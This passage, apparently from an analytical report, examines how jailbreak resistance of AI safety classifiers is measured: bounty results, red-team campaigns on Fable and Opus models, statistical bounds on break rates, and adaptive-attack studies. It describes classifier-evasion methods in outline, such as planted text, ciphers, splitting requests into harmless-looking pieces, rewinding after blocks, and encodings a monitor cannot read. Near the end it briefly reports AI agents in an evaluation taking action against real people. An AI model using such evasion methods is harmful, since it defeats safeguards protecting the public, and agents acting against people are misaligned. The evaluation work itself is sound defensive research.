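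Attackers also had more help in the demonstration than in the bounty program. An automated grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough, while bounty participants generally got one retry after feedback on a report. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts.

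Chance could also explain some of the difference. If testers had found universal jailbreaks in the prototype at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still have been about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The prototype was probably harder to break, since it refused nearly half of all traffic, but the two counts alone are weak evidence of this.

### The January 2026 comparison

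Cunningham and colleagues ran similar contests on four successive systems. The previous section compared the first two by their high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table adds the other two, both cascades.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Reported time to find them |
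|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100 hours for the one universal one |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average |
| Production cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours |

The production cascade had the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability. If the cascade were no more robust than the two filters, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

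The contests also changed. For the two cascades, the researchers raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions, and gave participants sample questions with the lists used to mark answers. They also paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that worked on only some questions. Better-informed testers might find more vulnerabilities, while lower rewards for partial attacks might lead them to report fewer. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the classifiers.

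Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result alone would have overstated how well the system held up against experts.

### The 1,000 hours before Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek reported that a bounty spanning more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreaks. According to Fable 5's system card, however, participants in this public contest attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The same classifier protected both models, along with similar probes trained on the same data, but the probe in the contest read Opus 4.8's activations instead of Fable 5's.

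By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at "on the order of 1,000 hours". They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task. Both tasks were among the simpler and more dual-use ones. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic described the contest's tasks as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber use. It said it had not seen successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks.

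A separate private contest did test Fable 5 and produced no successful jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions, but it was brief, and Anthropic's verification requirements limited the number of attempts. Participants in both contests lacked API access, which prevented highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked them.

SecurityWeek's report also says that independent red-teamers found no critical bypasses. The system card gives a more mixed picture of the outside tests:

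- The single-exchange jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed within hours worked on questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The extended version sometimes enabled several steps of malicious agentic work, but could not reliably complete long tasks.
- Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. It had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.
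- The testing company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the guarded Opus model to create ransomware, without success.
- ALICE, another tester, found inconsistent blocking of borderline dual-use requests but could not complete any of the tasks.

The institute's jailbreak took a small fraction of the bounty's hours, which makes it more worrying than the bounty result suggests. But the institute called its findings interim and warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long the findings took. It had spent part of that time adapting its methods to long agentic tasks.

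### Eleven candidate breaks of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 itself and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to produce a working exploit of a publicly documented vulnerability in an isolated test environment. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts.

| Candidate breaks | What Fable 5.1 did | Result |
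|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified and patched the vulnerability | Defensive work that the policy allows |
| 6 | Answered separate defensive or educational requests | No working exploit |
| 3 | Answered separate defensive or educational requests | A less capable model assembled an exploit from the material |
| 1 | Wrote separate components and ran the script that combined them | A less capable model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target |

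Anthropic concluded that Trajectory Labs had not obtained a working end-to-end exploit using Fable 5.1 alone or found a universal jailbreak. The successful approaches worked only on particular tasks and took a lot of manual work. Under the draft severity scale Anthropic proposed in July, these limits would lower the scores for breadth and ease of weaponisation.

The classifier followed Anthropic's policy in these sessions, so it is reasonable not to count them as classifier failures. But an attacker wants a working exploit, regardless of which model wrote which part. There was a success about every 18 hours if we count the four sessions that produced one, or about every seven hours if we count all 11 candidates. Neither count shows how much Fable added, because the weaker model might have succeeded without it.

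10a Labs also tested Fable 5.1 with more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and could not get the model to produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon.

Jailbreaks claimed outside a formal test may turn out not to be real. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic, after launching Fable 5, examined examples from a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken it. The company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

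### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Reports on other companies' models use different measures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* notes a similar difference between two earlier system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates over 200 attempts by automated attackers, while OpenAI's GPT-5 card reported how well the model resisted jailbreaks.

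For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports 93.5% recall on biology prompts that red-teamers had already written. This figure doesn't measure how long red-teamers would need to find a prompt that worked. The UK AI Security Institute's tests come closer to measuring that, since its testers repeatedly produced universal jailbreaks of the model's cyber safeguards.

FAR.AI estimates that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro can be broken for under $300. That estimate is in dollars rather than hours of red-teaming, and it doesn't cover Gemini 4.

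### Breaks, time and the quality of answers

A break rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the effort behind them, measured in queries or hours. Queries are easier to count, but one person with a script can send thousands of nearly identical ones. Hours better reflect the work an attack takes a person, but the developer usually has to estimate them.

The time to a break counts only the successful attacker's hours, so it excludes people who worked for a long time and found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 30 hours for the production cascade is how long the successful participant reported working on the attack, while all participants together spent 1,736 hours. If 50 people each worked for 30 hours and one succeeded, the time to a break would be 30 hours, but a typical person who planned to spend 30 hours would have a 2% chance of success.

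Testers also have to check whether the answers are useful. In many of the highest-scoring reports from the prototype bounty, participants had replaced the forbidden question with a vaguer, harmless-looking one, or had got very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details. Anthropic concluded that these participants had mainly exploited the grading system, and that many of their answers were much less useful than the scores suggested.

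The number of blocked attempts is also misleading, because most attempts would have failed without any safeguards. Anthropic replayed a random sample of the bounty prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced a harmful answer. Most of the others had changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. Safety training lowered the success rate to about 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but they can't be credited with stopping 99.5% of all attacks.

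### What no breaks in T hours can prove

Suppose testers find breaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each break is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in T hours is:

P(no breaks) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding none, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

If red-teamers find no breaks in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the break rate is about 3/T per hour, which means the lower bound on the average time per break is about T/3 hours.

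| Campaign | Hours without a universal jailbreak | Lowest average hours per break at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, cautious estimate | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Production cascade | 1,700 | 570 |
| Public bounty before Fable 5 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | 74 | 25 |

The true averages could be much higher. A test with no breaks can't distinguish a system that takes 2,000 hours to break from one that takes 2 million. The 74 hours on Fable 5.1 therefore reflect a test that could prove less, and don't show that Fable 5.1 is weaker than the prototype.

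The bounds look less reassuring after release, when many more people can attack the system. If 1,000 outsiders each spend ten hours on it, they will spend 10,000 hours in total, more than any campaign in the table at the start of this section. At one break per 1,000 hours, the worst rate consistent with the prototype's result, they would find ten universal jailbreaks on average. They would find about 17 at one per 570 hours and 400 at one per 25 hours, though many of the 400 would probably be the same technique.

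A developer that wanted at most a 5% chance of any break during those 10,000 hours would need a system that takes about 195,000 hours to break on average. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 584,000 hours of testing without a break, or nearly 300 people working full time for a year. Developers are unlikely to pay for that much testing before each release.

### When the assumptions fail

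The February 2025 demonstration shows what can happen when the break rate isn't constant. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five days without anyone passing all eight levels. At that point, the formula would have given a lower bound of 880 hours per success. Over the next two days, four participants succeeded in about 1,060 hours, or one per 265 hours. At a constant rate, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would be less than 1%.

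Participants probably got better as they learned how the classifiers behaved. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded people to keep going. Either way, the quiet early days were a poor guide to later results.

Learning also complicates the example of 1,000 outsiders. If the only way to break a system takes one person 100 hours of continuous work to find, 1,000 people who each give up after ten hours will not find it. Ten people who each work for 1,000 hours could find it easily, although both groups work 10,000 hours in total.

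Pooling beginners with experts causes a similar problem. Suppose ten experts and 90 beginners each spend ten hours attacking a classifier. The experts find one break per 200 hours of work on average, and the beginners never find any. The group has a 61% chance of finding nothing in its 1,000 hours, in which case the formula would give a lower bound of 330 hours per break. That bound is correct for the mixed group but too high for a team of experts alone.

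The number of hours reported for a red-teaming exercise depends on which participants are counted. Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours for the demonstration covers the 339 people who passed at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours, and the total number of universal jailbreaks found was still one. Counting everyone therefore makes the classifiers look almost three times as hard to break. The smaller figure is more informative about skilled attackers, but the 339 people aren't a neutral sample of them, because Anthropic selected them by their success.

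Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a far more modest claim than readers might infer from 1,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, and it is more useful to someone worried about an attack by a skilled team.

The number of hours is uncertain. For the prototype, Anthropic divided its usage logs into short periods and counted every period in which a participant sent a query. It chose the length of the periods to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the bound on the average time per break could be anywhere from about 1,080 to 2,480 hours. Anthropic also notes that respondents may have overstated their hours, which would make these figures too high.

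Pay affects how hard red-teamers try. If a universal jailbreak takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, a $15,000 prize works out to $15 per hour. If it takes 570 hours, a $35,000 prize works out to about $61 per hour. Rewards for partial success add to this, but many security experts could probably earn more from other work. A fixed prize is also worth less per hour as classifiers improve, because each jailbreak takes longer to find. Anthropic switched its private Fable 5 bounty to hourly pay partly because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants engaged.

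A criminal group or a government might value a jailbreak far more than the prize. A tester might also keep a good technique secret if it could be worth more later. In the prototype bounty, participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so Anthropic acknowledged that larger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

Some test conditions make attacks easier than they would be in practice. Anthropic told the prototype's red-teamers how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. A real attacker would usually have neither advantage, and might lose an account after repeated attempts. The formula can't correct for these differences because it applies only to the people and conditions in the test.

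It also assumes that the system stays the same. Hours spent attacking an earlier classifier can't simply be counted towards a later one, as the prototype and the demonstration showed. The June 2026 bounty has the same limitation, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had different probes. Anthropic also retrained Fable's classifier after the Amazon researchers reported their technique, so the launch tests covered an earlier version of it.

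Anthropic has run bug bounties both before and after deployment. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one for classifiers the company had not yet released. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a continuing one for deployed systems, which also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. A continuing bounty can accumulate far more hours than a test before launch, but the total is useful for the formula only if Anthropic records which version each person attacked and restarts the count when it changes the classifier.

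## How strong must a test attacker be?

A safeguard can block every attack from one tester and fail against another. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic gave the final version of its cyber safeguards to several outside groups to test. One partner sent harmful single-message requests, both plainly and inside 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own jailbreak, which worked on single questions within hours. The partner's test shows that Fable 5 resists attackers who copy public jailbreaks, but it didn't include attackers who write their own.

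A test therefore supports claims only about attackers no stronger than the testers. Strength has several parts, and a tester can be strong in one and weak in another.

### What an attacker can know and do

| What varies | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rules | Guesses what the classifier blocks | Knows its design or has its constitution |
| Feedback | Can't tell whether it fired | Sees every block, or even the classifier's score |
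| Retries | Loses the account after a few attempts | Keeps trying, and can return to the point before a block |
| Inspection | Reads only the model's answers | Reads the system's weights and activations |
| Computation | Types prompts by hand | Runs automated searches on many chips |

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, since such secrets tend to leak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this knowledge helps against one defence, which tries to detect instructions planted in text the model reads. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Fable's attackers have partial knowledge. Anthropic publishes its categories of cyber use, so they know roughly what the classifier blocks, but they don't have its constitution.

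Fable also gives attackers feedback by notifying users when Opus, a weaker model, has taken over. Without the notice, honest users might mistake Opus's answer for Fable's. But the notice also lets an attacker see which request the classifier flagged, reword it, and check whether the notice goes away. At launch, Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models. Hiding a fallback gives attackers less information, though a careful one might still notice the drop in quality. But a biologist would then get worse answers without knowing why.

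An attacker's ability to return to an earlier turn matters most in long tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which a model openly tries to write exploits for a browser component. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. An attacker who can return to the turn before the flag keeps all the model's earlier work instead of having to start again.

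Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for inspecting a system. The attacker may see the whole system, only its outputs with their numerical scores, or only the final text. Fable's customers see only the final text and the fallback notice. Anyone can download an open classifier such as Llama Guard 4 and inspect all of it.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took. They argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can defeat it in 24 hours. A classifier could meet Anthropic's goal of withstanding several days of expert attack and still fail this test.

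### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defence by replaying attacks that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tuned an attack to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

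Two defences that add instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist known attacks, the share that got through rose from 2% to 96%.

Four of the defences were separate filter models, the design closest to a safety classifier. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. These figures don't apply directly to the classifiers on Fable or GPT-6. The attacker received each filter's confidence score, which Fable's users don't get. Three of the filters were small models, and the test used planted instructions, which can look like ordinary office messages. A cyber or biology classifier can also check the answer for dangerous material.

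The results show that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence about an attacker who adapts. This also applies to GPT-6 Astra's 97.3% refusal rate on prompts written to break earlier models, because the attackers had no chance to adjust them to Astra.

Automated attacks weren't always the strongest. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A developer who tests only with automated attackers will therefore probably miss some attacks. The comparison favours the humans because it pools their attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the program.

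### Anthropic's automated attacker

Anthropic's internal evaluation, called rewind-attacker, gives an automated attacker two things that participants in the Fable 5 bounties lacked: API access and the ability to rewind after a block. Anthropic describes the version it used for Fable 5.1, which works as follows:

1. Anthropic takes a language model without safeguards and prompts it to act as a human red-teamer seeking offensive cyber help from the guarded model.
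2. It gives this attacker a concrete goal in an isolated test environment. The tasks cover ransomware, large-scale data theft, exploiting known vulnerabilities, remotely controlling compromised machines and self-replication.
3. The attacker can call the guarded model up to 400 times. It learns when the safeguards block a request, and it can return to an earlier state and try something else.
4. A program checks whether the attacker has achieved the goal.

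The last step is an advantage over tests that rely on a model to judge the answers, because an answer that merely sounds dangerous doesn't count. But the program doesn't check which model did the work. The attacker is also a language model and may be able to do parts of the task itself, as the weaker model did in Trajectory Labs' sessions. Anthropic has another model look for runs that pass by cheating, but doesn't say whether cheating includes the attacker doing the hard part itself. If it doesn't, the success rate could overstate how much the guarded model helped.

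In June 2026, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the evaluation with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 (one without refusal training) as the attacker. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%, which Anthropic did not see as a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use. In July, Anthropic reported a "very low attack success rate" for Opus 5, similar to that for Fable 5.

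Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the evaluation. It improved the test environment and added a monitor for attempts to escape from it. Two tasks no longer worked in the new environment, so Anthropic removed them and added seven others. It also switched to a newer model for detecting cheating and standardised on eight runs per model. It then reran the evaluation on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

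The new results can't be compared with the 5% from June, because changing the tasks can change the success rate even if the safeguards stay the same. Suppose the old set had 20 tasks and the attacker completed one, or 5%. Anthropic then removes two that the attacker failed and adds seven, for a total of 25. The attacker's rate would fall to 4% if it completed none of the new tasks and rise to 16% if it completed three. The four models in the new test can be compared with each other because Anthropic reran the older ones, but they can't be compared with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which it didn't rerun.

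Eight runs are also too few to measure an attacker's success rate on any single task precisely. If each run includes one attempt at every task, an attacker that fails a task all eight times could still have up to a 31% chance of completing it on the next attempt, at 95% confidence. The combined rate across all tasks is more precise, but it could be low even if the attacker can reliably complete one of them.

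Gray Swan, the company that hosted the Fable 5 bounties, provides a check from outside Anthropic. It trained an automated attacker called Shade on a range of red-teaming strategies, including techniques from its contests, and ran it against Fable 5.1 on tasks that Gray Swan wrote. Anthropic reports that Shade got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. In 24 scenarios involving vulnerable code, Shade got Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities and sometimes demonstrate them, which Anthropic's policy allows, but not to produce a working exploit. Against Opus 5, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 150 attempts at each of Anthropic's example tasks and completed none.

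### The gap between attacker and target

In the June evaluation, the attacker was always Opus 4.7, but the target changed from an equally capable model to a much more capable one. The drop from 73% to 5% could therefore be partly because Fable 5 is harder for Opus 4.7 to manipulate. The classifiers probably explain much of it, since they also flagged nearly every attempt on ExploitBench. Anthropic could separate the two effects by running Opus 4.7 against Fable 5 with the classifiers switched off, but it did not report such a test.

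Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the effect of capability directly. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 target models, including closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

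More capable attackers succeeded more often. Success against a target fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. For most targets, the researchers could predict the success rate from the gap between the two scores:

logit(s) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

Here, s is the success rate, a is the attacker's score and t is the target's. The logit of x is ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The median curve across the targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

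Panfilov and colleagues forecast results for human testers by treating a human as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The table shows what the median curve predicts at that score.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate for a human |
|---|---|
| 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this forecast is right, human red-teamers will find fewer jailbreaks in each new generation of models even if developers don't improve the safeguards. The models would be better protected against people of similar ability working alone, but not necessarily against an attacker with a more capable AI system. A human campaign that finds no jailbreaks would therefore become weaker evidence about the attackers who matter most.

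The forecast depends on doubtful assumptions. A score on a knowledge test is a crude measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, and near the top of the scale, a few wrong labels could account for the difference between two models. People also apply what they learn from one attack to the next, which the four methods don't fully capture. They may also have help from other AI models, which participants in the Fable 5 bounties were allowed to call, provided the tested model did the key intellectual work.

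The curve also fits some models badly. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than their scores predicted, probably because of their unusually heavy safety training. A developer can therefore make a model more robust than its capability alone suggests.

The study did not test separate classifiers, so its findings may not apply to them. A classifier is often smaller than the model it guards, as in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, so an attacker less capable than the guarded model could still be more capable than its classifier. However, Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and they suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion. Persuasion might work less well on a classifier that only scores text.

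A developer can reduce the gap by using its strongest model without safeguards as the attacker. Anthropic had Mythos 5 in June but used Opus 4.7, and the Fable 5.1 card doesn't name the attacker. A weaker attacker may realistically represent criminals using the open models of the day, but a low success rate then applies only to attackers at about that level.

### The June 2026 study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

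The most extensive outside test with automated attackers came from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. The attacker was an open model with its safety training removed. It could read the target's answers but had no other access to the target.

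Adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones on the newer models in the study. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or putting it in a template, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each model. An adaptive search, in which the attacker revised its prompts after reading the answers, succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5. Most of the adaptive successes came within the first two steps.

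The results below are from Franco's later revision of the study, which added Fable 5.1 and stricter judging. "Persuasion" means a single reframed prompt, with no second try after a refusal.

| Model | Search, all categories | Search, cyber | Persuasion, all categories | Persuasion, cyber | Attempts that got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 91.0% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
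| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 1.1% | 7.6% | 1.2% | 76.4% |

Most of the study tests the models' general refusals, not the domain classifiers. Only about 9% of the requests are in the cyber category, and some of those concern subjects such as phishing and data poisoning rather than exploits. The study has no separate category for biological weapons. Franco also says it doesn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring.

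The classifiers may still have been active. Franco sent the requests through a hosted API, where a flagged request to Fable gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Fable 5 returned nothing for 44% of the attempts in the table, and both Fable models did far better than Opus 4.8 on cyber requests but not consistently better elsewhere. Cyber classifiers would produce this pattern, but so would stronger refusal training on cyber requests, and the study doesn't show which was responsible.

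This uncertainty affects how to read Franco's conclusion that Fable 5's advantage came mostly from declining to engage. When Franco counted only attempts that got an answer, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. These rates are useful for comparing how the models behave when they answer. But if a classifier caused some of the empty responses, leaving them out removes the cases in which the safeguard worked.

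Judging was a weakness of the first version. The attacker's scorer flagged possible successes, and three language models voted on them, with two votes needed to confirm a jailbreak. One judge confirmed 99–100% of the attempts it saw, so one vote from either of the others was enough. The revised version uses five judges and requires four votes, which lowered the adaptive search's success rate from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5.

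The new judges also disagree widely, with the strictest confirming 20% of flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%. With both attack types combined, Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models however many votes are required. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but clearly better if four are needed.

Franco read small samples of the confirmed jailbreaks and found that some answers began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content. This supports the judges' decisions in those cases, but nobody has checked a large sample for all three models. The judges never saw attempts that the scorer had missed, so the true success rates could be higher. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and they warn that automated graders can be fooled in the same ways as the systems they grade.

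The attacker was also much weaker than the best available. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and its adaptive search went only three steps deep. Anthropic's attacker had 400 calls and could rewind. The 0.6% cyber rate for Fable 5 is therefore reassuring about cheap, automated misuse, but it is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a skilled team.

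Franco used a newer Qwen model against Fable 5.1, so a better attacker could account for part of the apparent fall in robustness since Fable 5. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised the success rates of both attack types by similar amounts, whereas the gap in the adaptive search disappears when only answered attempts are counted. In the study's figures, however, that gap shrinks but remains, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The much larger rise under persuasion is harder to explain by the attacker alone. Franco considers the direction of the change sound but its size uncertain, and has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

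## Does a tested safeguard stay robust after release?

A test result applies to one version of a safeguard, attacked by particular people or programs at a particular time. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 was hard to interpret because both the attacker and the model had changed. Any released model has the same problem, because attackers keep improving and developers keep changing the product.

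### Why a result ages

The most obvious reason a tested safeguard may become less robust after release is that people develop new attacks. When Anthropic first deployed its classifiers in May 2025, most language models had nothing similar, so jailbreakers had little practice attacking such systems. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), jailbreakers would probably develop techniques for defeating them over time, although defenders would improve too.

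Attackers can also strengthen an old technique, so a jailbreak that looks too weak to matter may later become a serious one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, built an automated system that refines attacks step by step. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how this system turned a less effective jailbreak of the company's classifiers into an effective universal one.

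A more capable model can weaken the protection even if the classifier stays the same, because requests that the classifier misses get better answers. The new model may also understand disguised requests that the classifier can't. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the example of an attacker and a model conversing in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

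AISI also compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into their defences. This is some evidence against Panfilov and colleagues' forecast that more capable models will be harder for people to jailbreak. But the products AISI compared had very different safeguards, which could hide a real effect of capability.

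A safeguard's robustness can also change when its developer updates it. Retraining a classifier to stop one technique, as Anthropic did in June 2026, can make it better or worse at stopping others. Tests run before the retraining don't cover the new version.

A policy change can alter a classifier's measured recall even when the classifier itself stays the same. When Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, answers that would have counted as misses became correct. By contrast, the company has tightened its rules in biology. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that its latest models had stronger limits on research that could also help someone make weapons. An old classifier judged by the new rules would appear to miss more.

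### Repeating the same test

To measure a change in the safeguard alone, a tester has to keep the tasks, the attacker and the budget fixed between versions. But an attacker that never changes eventually becomes too weak to represent real ones. Testers can solve this by running both the original attacker and a newer one on both versions. The table shows made-up success rates for such a test.

| Safeguard | Old attacker | New attacker |
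|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5% | 12% |
| Version 2 | 3% | 8% |

Version 2 is more robust against both attackers. If the developer tested each version only with the attacker available at the time, it would report a rise from 5% to 8%, making the safeguard seem to have got worse. An outside tester can complete the table only if the developer keeps the old version available.

Replaying recorded attacks is an easier way to repeat a test. Before its May 2025 release, Anthropic took successful jailbreaks from a bounty on an early version of its classifiers and ran them against two later systems. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming scored 93.1%, and the release candidate scored 98.3%. The comparison kept the tasks fixed but didn't include adaptive attackers, and later that year government testers found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers.

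FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports costs measured under identical conditions, but they all date from July 2026. FAR.AI would have to run the same attacks on later versions to show a trend.

### The UK institute's measurements

AISI has the longest public record of outside tests. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It measures how long its experts take to find one.

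The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with the second system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

AISI doesn't name the two systems. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, places the increase "between model generations", which suggests successive models from one company, but AISI's own description would also fit two companies with different safeguards.

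Each time also appears to come from a single successful search. If experts found jailbreaks at a constant average rate and the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one in 43 comparisons. The difference is therefore probably real, especially since the first technique was already public, but its size is very uncertain. Under the same constant-rate assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to more than 1,000.

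The results for biology don't carry over to other domains. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also found large differences between companies, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

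These times are for experts, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. A novice might also be unable to use the answers. The trend therefore measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards, not how likely someone is to cause harm.

The systems in the AISI report came out by October 2025, and AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer result in the same series. Its 2026 tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 included cyber safeguards, so those results can't extend a trend in biology.

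Outside testing can stop for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By the start of October, it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

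### What government testers found

AISI and CAISI have had much better access to Anthropic's classifiers than an ordinary attacker has. They tested several versions, including some on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models with full, partial or no safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. They also saw the classifiers' scores, the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and detailed rules on prohibited content.

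The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Planted text could mislead a classifier about the conversation it was evaluating. Attackers could also hide a harmful request with ciphers and other disguises, or split it into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic patched the planted-text weakness and used the other findings to improve its detection. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that technique. It doesn't specify the new structure, but the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described four months later addresses the same kind of disguise.

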